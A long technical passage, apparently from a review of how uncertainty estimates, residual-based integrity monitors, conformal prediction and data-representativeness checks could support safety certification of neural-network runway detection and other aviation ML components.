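With soft argmax, the mean error was between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels, depending on the image model. A conventional final layer gave errors from 1.46 to 10.59 pixels. The networks processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop, which is easily fast enough for a six-second time to alert. The predicted standard deviation was typically about 1 pixel, and the calibration curve was close to ideal but showed slight overconfidence. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

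Their printed loss function may explain some of the overconfidence. It gives the term that penalises large uncertainties twice the weight it has in the Gaussian log-likelihood. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would report standard deviations about 30% too small. The extra weight could be a misprint, but an applicant would have to find out, because even a smaller error would cause many more false alarms. If the true standard deviations were 20% larger than reported, a test with two degrees of freedom and an intended false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would have an actual rate of about one in 3,000.

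Four corners give eight image coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom, as in the altimeter example. On the validation images, the residuals closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution. The team then simulated a mistake it had seen the network make, in which the far end of the runway appears 184 metres too close. No pose fits those corners, and the residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

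This is good evidence that the test works for a gross error at one end of the runway. The team did not try a range of smaller errors, which would be harder to detect. Even if the monitor caught the fault in all 1,261 images and the images were independent, this would only show a miss rate below 0.24% at 95% confidence for that one kind of fault. The printed algorithm compares a probability density with the threshold and rejects high values, which would reject the consistent images, but the description and results match the usual test.

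Correlated errors are a more serious limit. If all four corners shift by the same few pixels, a slightly different camera angle fits the shifted corners almost perfectly, and the residual stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors would make a fault undetectable. Correlation is more of a concern here than with satellites, which are separate transmitters with largely separate faults, because one network finds all the corners in one image.

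They also prefer slight underconfidence to overconfidence, arguing that it keeps the test sensitive but causes more false alarms. Their own explanation of the test implies that underconfidence would make it less sensitive and cause fewer false alarms, because overstated uncertainties make the residuals look smaller. Underconfidence is still safer for the pose estimate itself, since it widens the stated range of possible errors.

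### From a residual test to a protection level

The 2025 study could detect faults but could not limit the error from a fault that passed the test. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, supply this missing part. For each direction, their protection level is:

**PL = g·λ + k·σ**

The second term covers ordinary noise. Bruvik and colleagues chose a total integrity risk of 10⁻⁵ and assigned half of it to this term, which makes k about 4.56. The first term covers an undetected fault. λ is the size of fault, measured by its effect on the residual, that the test misses with the permitted probability. The slope g converts λ into a pose error for the worst case, where the faulty corner and the direction of the fault cause the most pose error relative to the residual.

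They tested the formula on a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with 1 pixel of noise. At 2 kilometres, the four corners gave a protection level of more than 700 metres along the approach path, because moving closer and pitching the camera change the image in similar ways. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the level fell to below 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. The vertical figure would fit within ICAO's strictest Category I limit, but 140 metres is far beyond the horizontal limit of 40 metres. The simulation also allowed an integrity risk fifty times ICAO's.

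At 1 kilometre and with unknown orientation, increasing the number of keypoints from four to thirty reduced the level along the path from over 400 metres to below 26 metres. Designers could add runway markings or points along the edges as keypoints.

The result also depends on how often the network makes a gross error on a keypoint. Operators have fault rates for satellites from years of monitoring, but Bruvik and colleagues found no such statistics for neural networks. They therefore assumed that faults are independent and occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per corner.

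| Fault rate per corner | Probability of one faulty corner | Probability of two or more | Share of single faults the test may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 in 80 |
| 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | None: the budget is already spent |

With four corners and an unknown pose, the in-flight check can only cover faults in a single corner. Once the fault rate per corner exceeds about 1.3 × 10⁻³, the chance of two simultaneous faults exceeds the total allowed risk of 10⁻⁵, and no finite protection level is valid. The limit is lower if faults tend to occur together. To demonstrate a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, a developer would need 29,956 independent corners without a gross error, so the in-flight check still requires a large test beforehand.

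The protection level is also proportional to the standard deviations the network reports. If they are too small by a factor of 1.2, the noise term covers only 3.8 true standard deviations instead of 4.56. The probability that the error exceeds it rises from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, almost thirty times the allowed value. A deviation that looks minor on a calibration curve can therefore invalidate the integrity claim. Bruvik and colleagues accept that operational use would require a proven fault rate and validated calibration.

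Well-calibrated corner uncertainties don't guarantee well-calibrated position uncertainties. The protection levels use a linear approximation of the camera's geometry. In a 2024 study, Valentin and colleagues found that such an approximation was about a hundred times faster than the alternatives but overconfident in some situations. On real landing images, Klushyn and colleagues found that their corner uncertainties were well calibrated, and a Gaussian fitted much better than on COCO, but the resulting position uncertainties were less accurate. They attribute this to the linear approximation at long range and to small errors in the camera's assumed settings.

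### What EASA and Daedalean propose to check

In the second CoDANN report, Cima and colleagues first explain what an uncertainty figure means. A 95% confidence level means that, over many measurements, 95% of the intervals contain the true value, so the applicant has to define which measurements count. If one approach in ten is hazy, intervals that contain the true position in 99% of clear approaches but only 60% of hazy ones still have an overall coverage of about 95%.

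They then adapt a distinction from the international guide to measurement uncertainty. *Type A* methods use repeated observations, and *Type B* methods use any other evidence. A fixed network gives the same output each time it processes the same image, so a developer can instead compare successive video frames, add small amounts of noise or run several networks. Type B evidence includes the network's own uncertainty output, its errors on test data and results from simulation.

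Cima and colleagues want developers to test experimentally whether a network's own uncertainty predictions are calibrated, because mathematical results about training losses assume perfect training, which real networks don't achieve. If calibration is poor, developers can recalibrate the finished model, for example with *Platt scaling*, which fits a simple correction on validation data. Their report doesn't set a limit for acceptable miscalibration. One of its definitions would also need correcting before a standard could use it, because it counts a prediction as correct only if the true class receives a confidence above 0.5. With three classes, the true class could have the highest confidence at 0.4, and the prediction would still count as wrong.

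The report adds a requirement for components that feed a filter. A Kalman filter normally assumes that errors average zero and that successive errors are uncorrelated. A network with too little training data for some condition can violate both assumptions by making similar errors across a series of frames. The filter's estimated uncertainty would then shrink each time the error was repeated. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to examine average errors in separate parts of the operating range. The 2024 study also suggests using frames further apart in time or a filter designed for correlated noise.

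They are sceptical of relying on a monitor to compensate for a weak model. A monitor that has to recognise an unsafe scene may need to be as complex as the model it checks, and a safe fallback may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake, but stopping on a runway can be dangerous. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures and doesn't make the component work. They would assign a high assurance level to the network, its filter and its monitor as a whole.

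The objection about complexity mostly doesn't apply to the residual test, which uses conventional geometry and statistics and doesn't have to interpret the image. The objection about availability still applies. On COCO, Klushyn and colleagues discarded the 16 to 17% of keypoints with the highest uncertainty, which removved many gross errors such as confusions between left and right legs. A runway detector with four corners has few it can discard. If it discards one and the aircraft's orientation is unknown, the remaining three corners provide six coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves no redundancy for the residual test.

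The main weakness of learned uncertainty estimates is that they may not increase when a model fails on unfamiliar images. Klushyn and colleagues tested their landing system on foggy images from Charlotte Douglas International Airport, which differed from its training data. The system failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainties did not consistently increase, so a navigation filter would have given the wrong positions too much weight. The team calls for additional safeguards, such as detectors of unfamiliar inputs or integrity checks at the level of the navigation system. A residual test could catch the failures if fog displaced the corners inconsistently, but Valentin and colleagues tried theirs only on an artificial fault, and Bruvik and colleagues' protection levels come from a simulation.

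## The case for prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

The protection levels for the runway detector assume a shape for the error distribution, and they can be far too small if the errors have heavy tails. *Conformal prediction* doesn't need this assumption. It turns the output of a trained model into a set of answers that contains the truth with a probability the developers choose, such as 90%. The set can be a list of classes, a range of distances or an enlarged box around a runway.

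Developers can use conformal prediction without retraining the model or knowing how it works. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. The coverage guarantee holds for finite samples and for any error distribution, even if the model is poor. It requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

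### From score to set

The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the model's output for x badly. For a distance estimate, the score could be the absolute error.
2. Collect n calibration examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of each true answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the accepted miss rate.
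4. For each new input, output every answer whose score is at most q̂.

Suppose a detector draws a box around a runway, and the system's final box must contain the whole runway with 90% probability. Each calibration image's score is the furthest the true box extends beyond the predicted one on any side. With 19 calibration images, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the three largest scores are 7, 9 and 15 pixels, the 18th smallest is 9, so the system extends every new box by 9 pixels on each side. A box 100 pixels wide and 40 high becomes 118 by 58, which increases its area by 71%.

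The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Put the new image's score together with the 19 calibration scores. Because the images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, if there are no ties. It is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, and in exactly those cases it is no larger than the threshold. In general:

**1 − α ≤ P(truth in set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)**

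The upper limit also assumes no ties, and it means the sets are hardly more cautious than necessary. A bad detector still gets 90% coverage, but with larger boxes.

Training images can't be used for calibration, because the model has already fitted them and so their scores are too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also describes *full* conformal prediction, which uses all the data but retrains the model for every possible answer to every new input. This is impractical for a large image network.

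Developers can also combine the method with the learned uncertainties of the previous section by dividing each error by the standard deviation σ that the network outputs. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus q̂·σ. If the errors are Gaussian but the network's standard deviations are 20% too small, a 95% target gives a q̂ of about 2.45 instead of 1.96, which corrects the overconfidence without anyone having to detect it first.

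### What one calibration set delivers

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. An aircraft flies with a threshold from only one of them. If the data are independent and there are no ties, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a known distribution, which Angelopoulos and Bates give as:

**coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋**

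With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below about 88.4%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 points sufficient for most purposes, but in a safety assessment the lower tail matters. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often developers draw a bad calibration set.

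A slightly more cautious threshold solves this problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant in which developers choose the threshold so that coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence. With 1,000 calibration points, they would use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, and at least 95% of calibration sets would then give 90% coverage or more. Developers can also calculate how large a calibration set they need for the confidence they want, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does with the inverse of the beta distribution.

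Setting the threshold at the 916th of 1,000 scores leaves 84 above it. An ordinary test with 84 errors on 1,000 samples gives an exact binomial upper limit just below 10%, by the same calculation. Conformal prediction therefore needs as much data as a test for the same assurance. The difference is that conformal calibration fixes the error rate and finds how large the output has to be, whereas a test measures the error rate of a fixed output.

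This stronger guarantee needs independent data, not just exchangeable data, and it doesn't extend to full conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some scores, full conformal prediction would have no coverage at all on roughly a share α of data sets. The scores in their proof are artificial, but an authority that wants assurance about one particular component has a good reason to prefer split conformal prediction.

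An applicant will normally check the coverage on a separate test set, which adds more random variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of the measured coverage and shows that this distribution does not depend on the model or the data. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) identifies the distribution as a beta-binomial. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A measured coverage of 88% would therefore not prove that the developers had made a mistake.

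### How much data a small miss rate needs

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k can't exceed n. This requires:

**n ≥ 1/α − 1**

The second column below gives the minimum number of calibration points. With fewer, the method has to output every possible answer. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and for small α there is about a 37% chance that prediction sets based on a single calibration set will miss the true answer more often than the target rate. The third column gives the number of points needed for 95% confidence that they won't exceed that rate.

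| Target miss rate α | Points for a finite set | Points for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 9 | 29 |
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁷ | about 3 × 10⁷ |

The last column matches the sample sizes for a test with no failures. An airline with 400 flights a week would need about 480 years to collect 10⁷ approaches, so conformal prediction can't directly support a target near the limit for HAZARDOUS failure conditions. It is better suited to parts of a system that can tolerate frequent errors, such as the sign detector, which Pai allowed to miss 10% of images.

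### Why coverage needs a size beside it

A system that always outputs the whole camera image has 100% coverage of the runway but is useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an even odder procedure, which meets the coverage target exactly by ignoring the input and returning all possible answers with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise.

The three hypothetical sign detectors show how this affects the choice between models. Suppose the developers calibrate each one on the 1,000 images, all of which contain a sign, and define the score as 1 minus the probability of the true answer. The set for an image can be "sign", "no sign" or both.

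| Detector | Signs missed | Target coverage | Images with one answer | Images with both | Coverage on these images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 99.9% confident | 20 | 95% | 1,000 | 0 | 98% |
| A | 20 | 99% | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| B: always 70% confident | 300 | 95% | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| C: 99% on most, 59% on the rest | 50 | 99% | 900 | 100 | 99.1% |
| C | 50 | 99.5% | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

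At a 99% target, A outputs both answers for every image, because its confidence doesn't distinguish its misses from its correct answers. C misses more signs but still gives a single answer for 900 images. At 99.5%, C becomes useless too, yet the useless versions would look best if we measured only coverage.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting a histogram of set sizes. A large average indicates a poor model or score, and a wide spread is usually a good sign, because sets should be small for easy inputs and large for hard ones. A method can achieve the smallest average by covering easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely, so the smallest average is not necessarily the best. *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023) derives a formula for the expected size given the calibration data, which could help a team judge whether a coverage target would produce sets small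 enough to be useful.

Set size could also trigger an alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies several kinds of monitor to vision-based landing, lists conformal prediction among the methods that can discard overly uncertain outputs. But the coverage guarantee is for all outputs, including those the system discards. If half of all images get a set with every possible answer, and the system discards those sets, all the misses are in the half it keeps. A component with 90% coverage overall would then have only 80% coverage on the outputs it keeps.

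### The runway-detection study

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, applied the method to the first stage of a landing system. A detector draws a box around the runway, the system crops the image to that box, and a second model looks for the runway's corners in the crop. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the second model may not see all the corners, and if the box is too large, the corners are harder to locate precisely.

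The team fine-tuned two small, fast detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, the public dataset of runway images. It validated them on another 2,886 synthetic images, and the test set had 2,315 real and synthetic images. The team ran the conformal evaluation on 20% of the test images, about 463, and presumably used the rest for calibration.

It calibrated each side of the box separately. For the left side, the score is how far the true edge lies to the left of the predicted one, and the other three sides work the same way. A box fails if any side fails, so each side's miss rate was set to α/4, where α is the accepted miss rate for the whole box. This *Bonferroni correction* is valid however the four errors relate to each other, but it is usually too cautious. It also needs more data. In the earlier example with 19 images, each side would have a miss rate of 0.025,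 which requires at least 39 images. Using the largest of the four errors as a single score avoids the correction, but adds the same margin to every side.

The paper tests two kinds of margin, a fixed number of pixels added to each side and a proportion of the predicted width or height. It reports results for α = 0.3, a target coverage of 70%.

| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin per side | Stretch | mAP | C-mAP |
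|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | | | | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 1.16 | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 1.13 | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, none | | | | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 1.13 | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 1.11 | 96.7% | 52.7% |

*Stretch* is the average square root of the ratio of the new area to the old, so a stretch of 1.16 means an area roughly 35% larger. Coverage exceeded the target for all four versions, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to the Bonferroni correction. They also conclude that fixed margins give slightly better coverage, but with about 463 images the measured coverage has a standard deviation of around two percentage points, so the differences may be due to chance.

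The team's new metric is the *conformal mean average precision* (C-mAP). Ordinary average precision counts a detection as correct if its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the true box reaches a threshold such as 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. C-mAP also requires the *intersection over area* (IoA), the share of the true box inside the predicted one, to equal 1. As in ordinary average precision, the testers then average the precision over levels of recall. They don't average over classes because the runway is the only one.

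The two conditions conflict because enlarging the box makes it more likely to contain the runway but eventually lowers the IoU. If the detector in the earlier example had predicted the true box exactly, the added 9 pixels would reduce its IoU from 1 to 0.58. For a distant runway 20 pixels wide and 10 high, the fixed YOLOv5 margins would reduce a perfect IoU to about 0.2. This larger loss on small boxes probably explains why fixed margins lowered the ordinary mAP more than proportional ones did.

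The original detectors score above 96% on mAP but about 1% on C-mAP, because their boxes nearly always cut off a strip of the runway. This is to be expected even from an accurate detector, since only one box in sixteen contains the whole runway if each edge is equally likely to fall inside or outside the true one and the four errors are independent. The strips are often thin. When the score was averaged over IoA thresholds from 0.8 to 1, the original detectors reached 47% and 52%, compared with 81 to 82% for the conformal versions.

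However, C-mAP seems to add little to coverage as a measure of safety. A box that cuts off part of the runway lowers both precision and recall. If the failures are spread evenly over all levels of confidence and there is one runway per image, C-mAP is roughly the square of the coverage. For the four conformal versions, the squares are 59%, 58%, 57% and 55%, each within about three points of the reported C-mAP. An assessor could work out the share of incomplete crops directly from the coverage, but couldn't use C-mAP or mAP in a fault tree. C-mAP is more useful for comparing designs, because its IoU condition penalises those that achieve coverage with enormous boxes.

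The guarantee also applies only to runways that the detector has found, because the team must pair each true box with a prediction to compute a score. A safety assessment would have to add the probability that the detector misses the runway altogether.

A 70% target allows three incomplete crops in ten, far more than a landing system could accept without other safeguards. The other 80% of the test images, if available for calibration, would have allowed a target of up to about 99.8%. The box size at that target would better indicate whether the method is practical for landing. Applying Durand and colleagues' requirement of 10⁻⁴ per approach to each crop, with the Bonferroni correction, would require at least 39,999 calibration images.

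### Controlling a loss other than a miss

Coverage treats a box that cuts off one row of pixels the same as a box that misses half the runway. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that never increases as the set grows. Let λ be the size of the margin, R̂(λ) the average loss on n calibration examples and B the largest possible loss. The developers choose the smallest λ for which:

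**(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α**

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. Suppose the loss is the share of the runway box that the crop cuts off, so B = 1. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.01, the team would increase the margin until the average loss on those images was no more than 0.9%. The B/(n + 1) term adds the remaining 0.1%, which allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. The rule needs at least B/α − 1 calibration examples, because with fewer this term alone would exceed α. If the loss simply records whether there was a miss, the rule becomes ordinary split conformal prediction.

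The team tested the rule on a network that marks polyp pixels in medical images. The team used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for evaluation, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the rule missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. It therefore met its target on average, but many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

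An expected loss of 1% could mean that every crop cuts off 1% of the runway or that one crop in a hundred misses it entirely. The second case is much more dangerous, so developers should choose the loss according to what the next stage can tolerate. If the corner-finding model works as long as the crop contains at least 98% of the runway, the loss should be 1 when the crop contains less than that and 0 otherwise.

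The rule fails for losses that can rise as the set grows. One minus the IoU is such a loss, because the IoU falls as a box grows beyond the runway. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They propose replacing the loss at each λ with the worst loss at any larger λ. This doesn't help with the IoU unless the developers restrict the range of margins, because a huge box always has a very low IoU. Zouzou and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating for containment, which cannot get worse as the box grows.

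Recent work looks for weaker conditions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof depends on stability, meaning that adding one example hardly changes the calibration result. A loss that sometimes rises could still have a guarantee if the calibration procedure is stable enough. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways of removing the rises. Smoothing the average loss gives a lower curve than smoothing each example's loss, but the first method compares its curve directly with α, without the finite-sample correction. An applicant who needs a guarantee for a limited data set would therefore have to smooth each example's loss, which is more cautious.

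### Flight tests, collision avoidance and trajectories

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to warn a test pilot. In the simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the monitor compares that state with the nearest safe and unsafe examples from earlier simulations. The method uses 50 unsafe flights to calibrate the alert threshold for a chosen miss rate.

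The team repeated the calibration with ten data sets and tested the monitor on 500 trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the target. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, gave fewer false alarms, but engineers can use it only if they can write down the safety limit. With 50 unsafe examples, the lowest possible target for the miss rate is about 2%. Even in the split version, which has the stronger guarantee, with a target of 10%, one calibration set in twenty would give a miss rate above 17%. A quarter of a second is also very little time for a human to react, as Pai allowed a taxiing pilot three seconds.

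In collision avoidance, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to mark the edge of the ODD. It starts from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of a system based on ACAS X and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and evaluates the resulting ODD on a million further samples for each. The threshold allows the monitor to wrongly exclude 10% of valid states. This limits false exclusions, which make the system unavailable, but it doesn't limit false acceptances of states outside the ODD, which are more serious for safety.

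Coverage is harder to guarantee for forecasts of other vehicles' movements, because successive positions depend on each other and are not exchangeable. In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) therefore continuously adjust their intervals for the other vehicles' control inputs. The intervals widen after each miss and shrink a little after each success, so that the long-run miss rate approaches the target. They then calculate every position another vehicle could reach with inputs inside the interval, and the planner avoids that area. They tested the method in simulations with driving data and in an experiment with Boeing vehicles.

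Setting the miss rate for each of N vehicles to 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N) limits the chance of missing any of them to γ. For five vehicles and an overall limit of 5%, each interval needs about 99% coverage. The formula assumes that the vehicles act independently given what has happened so far, which may not hold for aircraft that respond to the same controller. Continuous adjustment also requires the true answer soon after each prediction. A prediction of another aircraft's position can be checked within seconds, but a camera system that misses a runway sign may never receive the correct answer.

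## Whether test data represent operation

All four proposals use existing data to draw conclusions about future flights. If those data differ from the data encountered in operation, each proposal fails differently. A bound from learning theory limits the error only on new data like the training set, so it no longer limits the error in service. A test measures the miss rate for the wrong mix of conditions. An error estimate can stay small while the errors grow, as Klushyn and colleagues saw on foggy runway images. Cima and colleagues accept learned uncertainty estimates only for data from the development distribution. A prediction set loses its guaranteed coverage because the new images and the calibration images are no longer exchangeable.

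More data of the same kind does not help, and EASA treats an assessment of the data as a prerequisite for any generalisation bound.

### What EASA asks applicants to measure

EASA calls data complete if they cover the whole ODD, and representative if they also cover it in the right proportions. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) created a new version of the public runway images that Valentin's and Zouzou's teams used. They divided the approach, from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, into three segments and placed the aircraft at ten random positions in each segment for every runway. They drew the positions evenly from the permitted ranges, up to 3° to either side of the centre line. These positions cover the edges of the ODD well, but real aircraft stay mostly near the middle, and at constant speed they spend 26% of the approach in the furthest segment,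 which contains a third of the positions.

Developers can correct a mismatch like this if they know the real proportions. Suppose a detector misses 9% of runways in the furthest segment, 3% in the middle one and 1.5% in the nearest. Its average miss rate is 4.5% if the three segments count equally, but 4.0% if they are weighted by the time an aircraft spends in each.

| Measure | How it works | Main limitation |
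|---|---|---|
| Hypercubes | Divide the ODD into cells and count the examples in each | The number of cells explodes |
| Goodness-of-fit tests | Compare the distribution of a parameter, such as time of day, with the expected one | Someone must know the expected distribution |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Plots the data along the two or three directions in which they vary most | Experts must interpret gaps and clusters |
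| Sample-wise similarity | Compares the examples in two data sets | Both sets may omit the same conditions |
| Entropy | Looks for examples so complex that the data set probably has too few like them | Depends on which elements the developers measure |
| Distribution discriminator | Estimates the probability that data come from the intended distribution | Developers must choose other data to test it on |

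If engineers split distance, speed, light and weather into five ranges each, the sign detector's ODD has 625 cells. With ten parameters split the same way, it has almost ten million, and most of them are empty in any realistic data set. EASA expects that deciding which empty cells matter will take extensive expert judgement.

For goodness-of-fit, EASA suggests standard methods such as the chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. It wants applicants to set the requirements for a method before they apply it, so that they do not choose one because their data happen to pass. But passing such a test is weak evidence that the data represent operation. If rain occurs in 1% of operation, a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing no rain, so its absence is not suspicious. The sample would need about 300 images for that chance to fall to 5%. This calculation also assumes that somebody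 has already identified rain as a condition to check.

### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP final report, published by EASA, describes the team's trials of many of these measures on aviation data. In a PCA plot of aircraft damage photographs, the dents were spread fairly evenly. The lightning strikes, with only 37 photographs, formed one tight cluster and one very sparse cloud. This could mean that lightning damage varies little and the photographs are unrepresentative, or that it varies a lot and the photographs barely cover it. The team could not tell from PCA which was true.

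The team then added altered copies of existing photographs to the data set. The plot filled up, and the team considered the effort worthwhile. However, the copies contain no new lightning damage, so an applicant could apparently improve this measure of completeness without photographing another aircraft.

Other measures gave even less information. Similarity analysis was inconclusive in preliminary trials, so the team did not apply it to the aviation tasks. Neither PCA nor entropy suited the numerical summaries of air traffic control recordings. Cleanlab, a commercial tool that looks for labelling errors, flagged three damage photographs, all correctly labelled. The team had to run it on data the model had already seen, which probably caused the false alarms. Cleanlab did find near-duplicates among the lightning photographs, which is useful because duplicates make a small data set look larger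 than it is.

The team found it easier to compare two data sets than to judge whether one matches the real world. A consistent way to do the latter "remains an open challenge". Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but none of the methods they tested could isolate any of them. As a modest first step, the final report suggests that applicants document how they addressed these factors and that experts judge whether the reasoning is sound. This fits aviation's reliance on a rigorous process, but it does not give the safety assessment a margin in percentage points.

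### Why listed conditions cannot capture an image

EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible image background. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the images that a camera could take make up a small and irregular part of all possible combinations of those numbers. Developers therefore reduce each image to a few properties, such as its brightness and the distance to the runway, and check how those properties are distributed.

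Cima and colleagues explain that a fair sample of images from operation will have the same distribution of brightness as operation, so a different distribution is evidence against the sample. But a matching distribution does not show that the sample is fair, because runways in a desert and runways in a forest can produce equally bright images.

Bougacha and colleagues' data come close to a controlled experiment on this point. The team specified each aircraft position once and produced the image with five tools: three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). Distance, angle and time of day were therefore nearly the same for all five, and only the appearance of the scene differed. After removing faulty images, the team had about 110,000 from 260 large airports. It reserved about half the airports for testing, so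 no detector was trained on the test runways.

The team trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings: five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Those trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, worked reasonably well on each other's images but less well on three-dimensional scenes. A goodness-of-fit test on the aircraft positions would have found little difference between the X-Plane images and the rest, although the difference greatly affected the detector's performance.

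The detector trained on all five sources had the best average, partly because none of the test sources was new to it. The detectors trained without one source are more informative, and most came close to the full version even on the source they had not seen. Variety in the training data therefore seems to protect against some changes that nobody has listed. These tests used only synthetic images in good weather, so they do not show whether variety also prepares a detector for a real camera.

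A second experiment compared two detectors near the edge of the ODD. One learned to find only runways approached from within the permitted ranges of position and angle. The other also learned from approaches slightly outside those ranges. In the test, the first found about 57% of the runways just outside the ODD and the second about 95%. The first detector had presumably learned to ignore such runways, so we can't infer from its misses how quickly performance declines beyond the boundary. But the result suggests that reliable behaviour near the edge requires training data from both sides of it.

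### From simulator to camera and from day to night

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used two sets of training images. The real set had 1,000 daytime images from 19 US airports. The synthetic set had 10,000 images of 199 airports, generated with X-Plane, and half were night scenes. They tested the detectors on 200 daytime and 200 night-time real photographs from eight airports that were in neither training set. The scores are average precision in percent, averaged over several definitions of a correct box.

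| Training data | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with feature alignment | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained on real daytime images lost almost three quarters of its score at night. A bound or a test based on daytime images would not have revealed this drop. Synthetic night images recovered much of the loss, but every detector still scored at least 14 points lower at night than by day. Feature alignment, which trains the network to represent real and synthetic runways similarly, made little difference at night. With 200 images from eight airports, differences of one or two points may well be due to chance.

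Chigot and colleagues did not report how a detector trained on synthetic images without night scenes performed at night, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the night scenes and how much from the greater variety of airports. Variety probably matters, because a detector trained on 10,000 synthetic daytime images scored 59.0 on real daytime images, slightly more than the one trained on real photographs.

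An assessor can easily check for missing night images, because any reasonable ODD lists the time of day. Counting the training images by time of day would have revealed the problem before anyone trained a detector. The X-Plane result is more worrying, because an assessor could not have found that problem with the same kind of count.

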